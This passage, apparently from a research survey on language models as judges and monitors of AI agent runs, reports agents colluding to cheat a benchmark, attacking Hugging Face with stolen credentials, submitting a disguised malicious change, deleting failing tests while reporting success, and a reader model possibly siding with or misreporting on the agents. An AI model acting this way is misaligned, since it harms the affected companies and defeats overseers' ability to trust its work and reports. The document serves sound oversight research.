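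*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use images and software tools to carry out a user's requests. A run passes only if it meets five conditions, including that the agent finished the task, caused no side effects and gave accurate information. Three experts labelled 100 runs, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.782. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the experts' majority label on 86 runs, for a kappa of 0.709.

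The judge rejected 12 of the 44 runs that the experts had passed, but accepted only 2 of the 56 that they had failed. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the agent success rates it reports as a lower bound. The judge's kappa with the expert majority was 0.709, and comparing that with the experts' 0.782 with one another understates how far the judge falls short of a human reviewer. By the reasoning above, a fourth expert as reliable as the other three would match the majority on about 93% of runs, for a kappa of roughly 0.87.

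A second judge in the same study checked whether the simulated user had behaved coherently. It agreed with people on 77% of runs, but its kappa was lower than the first judge's. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of incoherent behavior, which makes the answers lopsided.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone whose 26 apps hold the messages, payments and travel plans of a fictional user. GPT-5.4 Mini received the agent's actions, a screenshot for each step and the final answer, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of 128 runs (kappa 0.77). It passed 6 runs that the annotators had marked as failures and failed 8 that they had marked as successes.

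Only one person labelled each run, so the model's kappa of 0.77 can't be compared with agreement between two people. Its kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. The four annotators may have applied different standards, or some may have had harder runs. Chance also contributes to the range, since each annotator labelled only 26 to 47 runs. A second person's labels on even 30 of the runs would have given a rough estimate of human agreement to compare with the model's.

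All 128 runs also came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6. Kappa was only 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. These samples are small, but the drop is a reason to check a judge again when the agent changes.

### Strict judges, lenient judges and rankings

Two models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. When the methods used GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes that the judges had rejected, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence. When the methods used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 were failures that the judges had accepted. In many of those failures, the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as that the car park be the *nearest* one.

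Models that judge runs therefore do not always share the favourable bias that Zhou and colleagues found in simulated customers. More capable models also do not always agree better with people. When Jang and colleagues rescored their 128 runs with five other models, the full-size GPT-5.4 did worst, with a kappa of 0.51. It accepted only one run that the annotators had failed, but it rejected 27 of the 52 they had passed, whereas the smaller version had rejected eight.

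For a monitor, where missed cases are more dangerous than false alarms, the strict kind is the safer choice.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether judges rank agents as people do. They calculated success rates for each of the four agents on each of six benchmarks, once from the human labels and once from each judge's verdicts. The most accurate judge's rates put the 24 agent-benchmark combinations in nearly the same order as the human labels did (rank correlation 0.97). Across all 30 judges, more accurate judges tended to produce rankings closer to the human one (correlation 0.89). However, the choice of judge could still move a combination by up to 13 places.

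This is good evidence that an accurate judge can rank agents, but ranking oversight tools may be harder. The six benchmarks probably differ in difficulty, which would spread out the 24 success rates and make their order easier to reproduce. A developer choosing between two versions of a summary page is comparing options that differ much less. A view can also affect people and models differently, whereas these judges and annotators assessed the same finished task.

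Agreement between models is no substitute for human labels on agent runs too. Excluding GPT-5.4, the judges that Jang and colleagues compared agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.90 but with people at only 0.67 to 0.79, so they evidently share some mistakes. Ma and colleagues rescored their runs with two more models and found nearly the same ranking of agents, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The choice of judge model therefore hardly affects their ranking, but people might still rank the agents differently.

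Both teams also checked whether judges favour agents from their own company, and found no sign of it. In Jang and colleagues' data, a Google judge passed OpenAI agents more often than the OpenAI judge did, by an average of three percentage points.

### From outcomes to steps to causes

One might expect agreement to fall as questions get harder, from whether the agent succeeded, to whether it did each step properly, to why it went wrong. The table compares the results, with kappa in brackets. The kappas for Bedi and colleagues and for Wang and colleagues are calculated from their published percentages and counts, and those for Wang and colleagues are approximate.

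| What reviewers decided | Sample | Judge | Human–human | Human–model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes meet the rubric (Bedi and colleagues) | 60 subtasks | GPT-5.4 | 93.3% (0.87) | 93.3% (0.87) |
| Task succeeded (Wang and colleagues) | 931 runs | 30 combinations | 88.4% (0.77) | 76.4–90.9% (0.53–0.82) |
| Run meets five conditions (Ma and colleagues) | 100 runs | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | (0.78) | 86% (0.71) |
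| Task succeeded (Jang and colleagues) | 128 runs | GPT-5.4 Mini | Not measured | 89% (0.77) |
| Run meets each criterion (Jang and colleagues) | 1,094 criteria | GPT-5.4 Mini | Not measured | 86% (0.69) |
| Evidence allowed the next analysis (Peng and colleagues) | 60 packets | Three models | (0.76) | 67–88% (0.26–0.67) |
| Conduct was acceptable (Peng and colleagues) | 60 packets | Three models | (0.68) | 53–70% (0.19–0.47) |

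The rows differ in subject, models, reviewers and type of question, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

Jang and colleagues compared human annotators' judgments with a model judge's, both on whole runs and on each item in a list of criteria, such as whether the agent had opened the right app or sent the message. Kappa was 0.77 for whole runs and 0.69 for single criteria. The judge was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower kappa to the imbalance in the answers, since 67% of the criteria were met. The imbalance explains only about a third of the drop, because with the same chance agreement as for whole runs, kappa for the criteria would still have been only about 0.72.

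The judge's agreement with people varied modestly with the type of criterion. It disagreed with them on 11.5% of criteria about opening an app and 15.1% of criteria about reporting an answer. It made no errors on 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something, and Jang and colleagues call it perfectly reliable on that type. But a judge with a true error rate of 10% would get 27 in a row right about 6% of the time, so 27 criteria are too few to support that claim.

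The pattern doesn't hold for every annotator either. The annotator whose verdicts on whole runs agreed least with the judge's (0.64) had the highest agreement on single criteria (0.72). Jang and colleagues suspect the cause is borderline runs, in which the agent met most but not all of the criteria. Two reviewers can agree on every fact about such a run and still disagree on whether it was a success.

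In Peng and colleagues' data, two of the three models agreed with the experts less on the agent's conduct than on whether the evidence allowed it to continue. The third, DeepSeek, agreed with them more on conduct. The experts also agreed with each other slightly less on conduct (0.68) than on the evidence (0.76), so the two models' lower agreement may be partly because the question about conduct was vaguer.

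Locating errors in a run is much harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict on it. On TRAIL, the best model of 2025 scored only about 11%, and newer ones did little better in a single reading. These scores are not comparable with the percentages in the table, because a long trace offers far more than two possible answers. There is also no human score to compare them with, and inconsistencies in TRAIL's answer key suggest that a second group of people might not agree very well with those who wrote it.

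Reading a run piece by piece greatly improved the precision of error locations in Madvil and colleagues' test, but it lowered agreement with human reviewers in iOSWorld. Jang and colleagues tried a judge that saw one screenshot at a time and counted a criterion as met if any single screenshot seemed to show it. This judge was too lenient on 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that saw the whole run, and its kappa for whole runs was 0.61 instead of 0.77. Whether splitting a run helps therefore depends on how the judgments of the pieces are combined.

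There is even less evidence on the causes of failures. Two raters in Wang and colleagues' study sorted 30 of the judges' failures into seven causes and agreed on 29 (kappa 0.957). AgentMonBench's reviewers also mostly agreed on which decisions users had objected to. People can evidently agree on causes and questionable decisions when they work from a fixed list or a proposed answer. But neither comparison included a model doing the same task, and Wang and colleagues' raters were explaining judges' mistakes, not agents'.

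The results support only a cautious version of the idea. Agreement is somewhat lower for questions that need more interpretation, and it varies widely between models. None of the five studies asked both people and models why an agent failed, so the last part of the pattern remains untested.

### Verdicts are not monitoring questions

Every question in the table calls for a verdict on what the agent did. Agreement could well be higher on factual monitoring questions, such as which files the agent has changed, because they require less interpretation. It could also be lower if the view is confusing or if people overlook a field that a model reads easily.

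A judge can also agree closely with human verdicts after seeing very little of the run. Wang and colleagues varied what their own, simplest judge saw. GPT-5-mini matched the human labels on 90.6% of runs with 48 small screenshots, and on 87.1% with only three full-size ones. On many phone tasks, a few images are apparently enough to show whether the agent succeeded, but they would be of little use for listing every app it had opened. A view of the run could therefore be enough for accurate verdicts but not for answering an overseer's questions about the steps along the way.

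The same experiment comes close to comparing competing views of a run, at least for models. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini reached 91.2% with 16 larger screenshots but only 86.6% with 192 tiny ones. Adding a text description of the screen's buttons and fields to three screenshots made almost no difference. The human annotators always had a video and step-by-step screenshots of the full run, never the sets of 16 or 192 images, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the same version.

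None of these five studies had people and models answer the same monitoring questions from the same competing views. Work described earlier covers parts of such a test. *AgentGUI* compared two interfaces using only people, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared three renderings using only models. Hong and Roth tested both people and models, but on explanations of answers to general-knowledge questions, not on agent runs.

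Such a test would have to report agreement for each view separately. Suppose people answer 70% of questions correctly with either of two views, while a model scores 70% with the first and 85% with the second. A developer relying on the model would choose the second view, which is no better for people. A single kappa over all the answers could be acceptably high without revealing this problem.

COMPREHEND's twelve synthetic sessions would be an easy place to start, because anyone can regenerate the logs and the answer key. One group of people could answer the questions from the compiled view for six sessions and from the compact log for the other six, and a second group could do the opposite, so that nobody sees the same session twice. With six questions per session, each person would answer up to 72 questions. The models' answers from both the view and the log already exist, so only the human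 answers would need to be collected.

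## Model readers in real investigations of agents

An investigation starts with a record of something that went wrong, unlike a reader test, which starts with questions that have known answers. The investigators may not know what to ask about the record or have time to read it. If a language model reads it for them, its mistakes have more serious consequences than a lower test score, because people may never look at the parts it leaves out.

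### How the Hugging Face investigation worked

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began exchanging messages about how to cheat on the cybersecurity benchmark they were taking, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports these findings and the method behind them. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the last visit they had about 1,300 traces, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

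The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Their main method was a sweep, in which Sol went through every trace in sections and looked for one kind of behaviour. They ran twelve sweeps over the full set, including separate sweeps for agents attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people and trying to alert a person. In each section, Sol listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

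An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up parts of the traces, and wrote a report on how common and how serious the behaviour was. These agents often directed many sub-agents. The investigators worked from the reports, and they themselves read many of the messages and some passages from the traces, usually ones an analysis agent had picked out.

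Sol therefore searched the traces as a monitor, rated entries as a judge, and wrote the reports from which people learned what had happened. The work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, or around $300 per trace, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. That was more than three people could absorb, and they didn't have time to read or use much of the analysis from the sweeps on joint projects and team structures.

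### What people could check

The findings differ in how much they depend on Sol's judgement:

| Finding | How the investigators got it | What else supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents in the traces produced well over 95% of the relevant messages | An analysis agent searched for the authors of 100 random messages | It found the exact action behind 93 of them, and a likely author for six more |
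| When each action took place | A script estimated times from clock readings in the traces | OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sweep by Sol | General spot checks, with no published error rate |
| Almost no agent considered alerting a person | Sweep by Sol | Three to six of the ten flagged cases were genuine |
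| Agents rarely tried to avoid detection by people | Sweep by Sol, then an analysis agent's report | OpenAI's researchers had the same impression |

The first two findings are the strongest because whether an action in the trace produced the message doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The last finding is much weaker because it depends on what Sol counted as an attempt to avoid detection and on Sol having found most of the cases.

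When a reader is unreliable, its failure to find something is weak evidence that it is absent. On the second visit, the investigators had only about 285 traces. To learn how much of the attack these covered, they searched them for the writers of 15 messages about the attack and found three. OpenAI later searched the same traces more carefully and found six. A trace can also be incomplete or false, and no reader, human or model, can correct that from the trace alone.

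### What went wrong

Some of the analysis agents' errors were ordinary. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. When the investigators asked an agent to search all the traces for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up, although it found some useful examples of conflict between agents.

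The wording of a sweep also affected what it found. The first sweep for deception entirely missed one form of it, which only follow-up analysis revealed. The investigators then wrote a sweep for that specific behaviour and found at least 96 traces with clear examples, though they know of several more that it missed. A model asked to look for deception in general may therefore miss a particular kind.

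Sol's most worrying errors were in how it described its findings. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not state explicitly that it was malicious and deceptive, which METR says made the account substantially misleading. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, because the other agents had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

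METR found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose trace it was reading. The examples it chose may therefore make the agents look better intentioned, more impressive or better coordinated than they were. The investigators caught a misleading account of a malicious change, but they could not read deeply enough to verify every episode in their report.

METR also could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have spotted one. Better instructions reduced some of the problems during the investigation, but METR believes a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors.

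### When the reader resembles the agents

Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI model.

A second reader is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first reader's. Suppose two readers each miss 20% of deceptive actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of those actions will get past both, but if they make exactly the same mistakes, 20% will, and the second reader adds nothing. An agent and the model that reads its trace can also share mistakes. If the agent wrongly concludes that an action is acceptable, a reader with similar training may find the same reasoning convincing.

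The malicious code change may be an example. Some agents in the incident treated the shared message board as a legitimate authority and took problems there instead of to a person. The second analysis agent made a similar mistake when it counted other agents' approval in favour of the agent under review. We would expect this kind of error if agent and reader have similar ideas about who can give permission, but one case can't establish the cause, and a model from another company might have made the same argument.

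A model reader can share an agent's errors even if it isn't biased in the agent's favor, because the same text can mislead both. For example, if an agent misreads an error message, its reader may misread it in the same way. The same text probably misled both the classifier and the reading models in Poché and colleagues' experiments.

Evidence on how common such favouritism is remains mixed. Dubois and colleagues warn that model graders sometimes prefer their own output or that of similar models, and recommend measuring this in the data at hand because it varies. The two checks in the previous section found no sign that judges favoured agents from their own company. However, those judges were mostly deciding whether routine tasks had succeeded. If a judge and an agent share a view of what is acceptable, that view has less room to affect such decisions than decisions about whether an action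 was deceptive.

A model reader could also misreport deliberately. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and METR notes that reading about this cooperation could have made colluding with them more salient. If a model were inclined to protect other copies of itself, adding more copies as reviewers would not help.

Using a reader from another company would reduce this risk. OpenAI might not have wanted to send its models' unpublished reasoning to a competitor, but it could have run an openly available model on its own computers. Repeating just the sweep for deception with such a model would have shown how much the result depended on Sol. Some shared errors would remain, since models from different companies also tend to agree with one another more than with people.

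### Independence and feasibility

Critics have objected that the investigation was not truly independent. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI supplied the traces, the model that read them and the credits to run it, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators could not run the main model under investigation. Critics also note that access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

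METR concedes part of this. The investigators knew their work could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what they note in the text. When the investigators reported that their traces covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI repeated their analysis on a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and gave them a nearly complete set of traces.

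Sol's role strengthens the objection, because outside investigators can limit a company's influence by reading the evidence themselves, but here they relied on the company's own model to select and interpret much of it. People who learn of the results second-hand may not realize this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary that Redwood published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. He mentions the sweep behind this finding, but not that a language model did the reading.

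The case for using the model is that no other method would have been fast enough. Suppose each trace held only a million tokens, though many held more. At 400 tokens a minute, about normal reading speed, a person would need 42 hours to read one trace and about 54,000 hours to read all 1,300. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days have 216 hours, enough for about five traces. METR says a similar investigation without AI assistance would have been completely infeasible in the time available, and this arithmetic supports that.

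But the deadline was partly a choice. With more people and more weeks, the team still could not have read everything, but it could have verified more of the episodes in its report and read the analysis it had to set aside. It is reasonable to use a model when people can't read everything, but that doesn't make the model's findings more reliable. METR accepts this and says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

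### A rubric and a sceptical second reader

Researchers have more control when they know which behaviour they are looking for. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and others from the research lab's own work. It measures how often agents *oversold* their work, making it sound more complete or better tested than it was, and how often they weakened a check on their work without permission, which Transluce calls *monitor evasion*.

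The researchers began by reading individual sessions. They gave a short description of each behaviour to a model, Claude Fable, which expanded it into a rubric, a detailed set of instructions for judging a session. They rewrote the rubrics by hand where necessary, tried them on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases that the judge rated severe, and revised the rubrics again. They also compared the results with a small set of human-labelled sessions.

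The judge was Claude Opus 5. After revising the rubrics several times, the researchers added GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptical verifier. For every case the judge called severe, Sol wrote the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. People reviewed the disagreements and used them to improve the rubrics further.

The payment repair shows how much of a judge's decision the rubrics determine in advance. The agent deleted a failing test and reported that all tests passed. The rubric for monitor evasion lists deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code as an example, so the behaviour is present. A case is severe if it has serious consequences or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. The consequences might be minor if the change was still waiting for a colleague's review. But the rubric's examples of flagrant conduct include gaming a check and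 then reporting success without a caveat, so the judge should still call the case severe.

Some of the judge's instructions address the problem that METR had with Sol. The judge must ignore an agent's claim that a check didn't apply to its work, and an agent's belief that skipping the check was safe is no excuse. Only the user, or a clear instruction in the project's documents, can authorize skipping a check. Under a rule like this, approval from other agents would not have counted in favour of the malicious code change.

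In the public sessions, the judge found severe overselling in 1.8% and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. When behaviour is this rare, false positives can easily distort the results. The 1.9% rate for monitor evasion is about 95 of 4,990 sessions. If the judge wrongly called 1% of the harmless sessions severe, about 49 of those 95 would be false positives. The researchers therefore concentrated on avoiding them.

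The study provides much less evidence about missed cases than about false alarms. The verifier saw only sessions that the judge had already called severe, so it could remove cases but not add any. The rubrics also require strong evidence before the judge calls a case severe. If the judge missed half of the severe cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate of monitor evasion would be 3.8%. The published confidence intervals don't account for this kind of error.

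A verifier that argues for the agent's innocence would also have been a poor choice for the Hugging Face investigation, where the second analysis agent took that side unprompted and made a misleading account worse. If missed cases are the greater danger, the verifier should argue that the first reader was too lenient, and should look at cases that reader dismissed. Either way, it is worth using a judge and a verifier from different companies, as Transluce did, because this makes shared errors less likely.

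However, a rubric only helps with behaviour that someone has thought to describe. Nobody preparing to monitor the cybersecurity benchmark is likely to have written one for agents that set up a message board and recruit each other for joint projects. An open search has to come first, and its most useful product may be a list of behaviours that need a rubric.

### Checking scanners against people

Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to read some traces by hand before building a scanner to search them automatically. In their worked example, agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Reading some of the traces showed that agents were refusing to carry out key steps, often because they considered them too dangerous.

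A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models phrased them in many ways. The researchers therefore had a language model sort the traces into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first, the model sometimes tried to solve the cybersecurity challenge itself instead of classifying the trace, so the researchers had to clarify its instructions.

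Several of their recommendations make a model's reading easier for people to check. The model should explain its reasoning before giving a verdict and cite the passage that supports it, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the trace. An "other" category gives it a place for cases the researchers didn't foresee. Running a simple keyword search alongside the model also helps, since any trace on which the two disagree is worth reading.

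The researchers should then compare the scanner's results with human labels. One careful person is enough to label a plain fact, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but questions of judgement need several people, ideally ones who haven't seen the scanner's answers. If the scanner reports only what it finds, people should also read some of the traces it didn't flag. If the researchers change the model, they need to validate the whole set-up again, even if the instructions stay the same.

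By this standard, the sweeps in the Hugging Face investigation were largely unvalidated. The analysis agents followed up on entries that Sol had listed, and METR describes no set of human labels for measuring how many Sol had missed. Creating one in six days would have been difficult with traces of that length, but people could have labelled short sections, since Sol also read the traces in sections. Labelling even a few dozen sections in which Sol had listed nothing would have provided a rough check for common behaviour. Rare behaviour, such as deceiving people, would probably have required far more.

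### Dividing the work

All of these workflows are offline monitoring, which reviews runs after they have finished. This is too late to stop the agent, but it gives people time to read flagged cases properly. Usually the model searches all the runs and flags possible cases, then people decide which are genuine and how to respond.

How well people can check a model's findings depends on the number of cases. They can read all ten passages that Sol flagged when it looked for agents alerting a human and, given a few weeks, the roughly 180 severe verdicts in Transluce's public sessions. They can't read the traces of 700 agents that joined an attack, since each trace takes a person a week. For behaviour that common, the count will come from the model, and people can check a sample to see whether it is about right.

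With this division, the model needs to find most of the serious cases and rank them high enough for somebody to read, even if its decisions differ from a person's. A model that is biased in the agent's favor can fail at this even if it reports every event accurately. If it describes a malicious code change as a routine test and rates it 2 out of 5, the case will be in the results, but people with a thousand pages to read will probably never reach it.

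## Calibrating a model reader against a sample of human reviews

People who check a sample of a model's findings will catch some of its mistakes. If they choose the sample at random, they can also estimate how often the model makes such mistakes in the findings they didn't check, and correct its overall results. A hundred human reviews can improve conclusions drawn from thousands of model readings, though how much depends on what the developer wants to know.

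### Comparing two tools

Suppose people and a model answer the same questions from two views, A and B. The model's bias with a view is its score minus people's score. The gap between the views, as measured with the model, is then:

model gap = human gap + (bias with A − bias with B)

In this invented case, the model's scores resemble those in COMPREHEND:

| | View A | View B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
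| Model | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Model's bias | +0.11 | −0.12 | 0.23 |

The gap of 0.38 shrinks to 0.15, so a developer relying on the model would expect two and a half times the improvement that people get. This could easily happen if A is a summary page that people skim and B is a log that people can search but the model can't.

The developer can use a model that scores higher or lower than people to compare the two views, as long as its bias is the same for both. If the model scored 0.11 above people with both views, it would score 0.86 and 0.71, and the gap would still be the correct 0.15. A small difference in bias matters more when the views are close. If A leads by 0.05 in the model's scores but the model's bias favours A by 0.06, people do better with B by 0.01.

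Measuring the model's bias with both views requires people to score runs with both views, and those scores already give the human gap directly. The model is still useful if it can read many more runs than people can, or if the developer can reuse the measured bias for the next version of the tool. Reuse would save the most work, but it assumes that the bias stays the same when the tool changes.

### Estimating how common a behaviour is

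Now suppose a model judge flags 12% of runs for tampering with tests. Its *sensitivity* is the share of runs with tampering that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of runs without tampering that it leaves alone. The flagged share mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Writing *p* for the flagged share and solving for the true share gives:

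true share = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a model judge flags 12% of runs for tampering, and its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.95 when measured against human reviews, the estimated rate of tampering is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 runs, about 93 would involve tampering. The judge would flag about 75 of those and about 45 of the other 907, for a total of 120, or 12% of all runs.

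Epidemiologists know this correction as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper from 1978. It becomes unstable for rare behaviour because most flags are then false alarms, and the estimate is a small difference between two similar numbers. If the judge flags only 6% of runs, a single percentage point of specificity can double the estimate or reduce it to nothing:

| Specificity | Estimated true share |
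|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 0.96 | 2.6% |

Few studies measure specificity that precisely. If people review 100 harmless runs and find five false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for specificity is about 89% to 98%. Even if the model flags 12% of runs, this uncertainty alone would allow a true share anywhere from 1% to 13%. If specificity were 98.1% or lower, the corrected estimate for Transluce's 1.9% rate of severe monitor evasion would be zero. To show that specificity is above 99%, reviewers would have to read about 300 harmless sessions without finding a false alarm.

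Sensitivity is just as hard to measure. If 2% of runs involve tampering, a random sample of 100 will contain about two cases, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Reviewers can find more cases by reading extra runs that the judge flagged, but those runs exclude the cases it missed. Reviewers therefore also have to read unflagged runs, then weight the two groups by their sizes in the full set of runs.

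The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's J, summarizes the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the behaviour. The formula divides any error in the flagged share by J. Calculated from the counts that Peng and colleagues published for 40 reports with a failed check, J is 0.56 for DeepSeek, 0.50 for GPT-6-astra and 0.16 for Gemini. An error of one percentage point in Gemini's flagged share would therefore shift the corrected estimate by about six points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis showing that the corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one.

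### Borrowed error rates

Developers often want to reuse a judge's error rates from one agent or tool on others, but this can make comparisons less accurate when the rates differ. Suppose agent A tampers with tests in 10% of its runs and agent B in 8%. The judge catches 80% of the tampering by either agent, but raises false alarms on 5% of A's harmless runs and 10% of B's, perhaps because B's traces are more confusing. It flags 12.5% of A's runs and 15.6% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 10% for A and 14.1% for B. B already looked worse in the raw figures, though it tampers less, and the correction widened the false gap from 3.1 to 4.1 points.

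Fiedler found the same failure in real data, where two model judges marked two smaller models' answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. One of the comparisons that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. In a simulation with a poor judge, correcting the verdicts with shared error rates gave worse results than leaving them uncorrected once the judge's quality differed enough between the two models.

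Judges of agent runs can be just as inconsistent as these judges of exam answers. In iOSWorld, the judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.77 on one agent's runs and 0.49 on a small sample of another's.

Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model under comparison and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the error rates are not safe to share across models. If it includes zero, they may be, but a small sample will often produce such an interval even when the rates differ. The check also requires human labels for every model, so sharing the rates saves much less labeling.

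### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023, corrects a model's average without estimating its error rates. The model scores every run, people review a random subsample, and the average difference between them becomes the correction:

estimate = model's average over all runs + average of (human score − model score) over the reviewed runs

Suppose a model judges 2,000 runs and passes 70% of them. People review 100 of these, chosen at random, and agree with the model on 88. Of the other 12, they reject ten that the model passed and accept two that it failed. The average difference between the human and model verdicts is (2 − 10) ÷ 100 = −0.08, so the estimated success rate for all 2,000 runs is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62, or 62%.

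The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another:

standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ reviewed runs + variance of the model's scores ÷ all runs)

The differences are 0 for 88 runs and plus or minus 1 for the other twelve, so their variance is 0.12 − 0.08², or 0.1136. The variance of the model's pass-or-fail scores is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The standard error is √(0.1136 ÷ 100 + 0.21 ÷ 2,000), or 0.035. (The formula treats the reviewed runs as a separate sample, which makes little difference when they are only 5% of the total.)

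With the 100 human reviews alone, the standard error would be √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or 0.049. PPI therefore narrows the margin of error from about 9.5 percentage points to 7. Getting the same precision from people alone would take about 190 reviews.

This is a useful gain, but it depends on people and the model rarely disagreeing. PPI replaces the variation in the human scores with the variation in the differences, so it helps only if the differences vary less. For rare behaviour they often vary more. The table applies PPI to the tampering judge, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, 100 human reviews and 2,000 model readings:

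| True share of runs with tampering | Standard error, people alone | Standard error, PPI |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| 2% | 0.014 | 0.023 |

When 9.3% of runs are real cases, using the model improves the estimate about as much as 23 extra human reviews would. When only 2% are, the model makes the estimate considerably worse, because it raises more false alarms than there are real cases.

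A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this loss by giving the model an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (model's average over all runs − model's average over the reviewed runs)

The method uses the weight λ that makes the estimate most precise, where λ = 0 gives the model no influence and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. If model readings are plentiful, the human reviews then give the same precision as 1 ÷ (1 − r²) times as many human reviews would alone, where *r* is the correlation between human and model scores. So 100 reviews are equivalent to about 530 at a correlation of 0.9, but only 133 at 0.5 and 110 at 0.3.

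For yes-or-no verdicts, *r* is close to Cohen's kappa when yes verdicts are about equally common from people and from the model. The judge in MM-ToolSandBox, with a kappa of 0.71, would make 100 human reviews as informative as about 200. Gemini had a kappa of 0.26 on whether reports acted on invalid evidence, so it would make 100 reviews as informative as about 107, which hardly justifies setting it up.

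*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts PPI with methods that model the judge's errors explicitly. PPI only has to correct the judge's average bias, so it doesn't divide by J. In Fiedler's simulations of comparisons between two models, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about 95% of the time, even with poor judges. But PPI++ needs a separate set of human reviews for each model being compared.

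The same goes for oversight tools. To compare two views with PPI, a developer uses human answers to estimate the model's bias with each view, then subtracts the difference between those biases from the gap between the model's results with the two views. This is the formula for comparing tools, with measured biases. The extra model readings make the result more precise, but people still have to use both views.

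The methods so far depend on choosing the runs that people review at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying PPI to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results don't influence which cases people review. In oversight, earlier results usually do influence this, because people open the runs that look interesting. If the reviewers in the success-rate example had read only runs that the model passed, they would have rejected one in seven, and the estimate would have fallen to 56% instead of 62%. Newer versions of PPI can handle some kinds of selective review, but it is simpler to set aside a random sample and keep it separate from the runs that people read for other reasons.

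### The alternative annotator test

PPI corrects an average but doesn't show whether the model could replace a reviewer on individual items. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this, intended for questions without an answer key. At least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.

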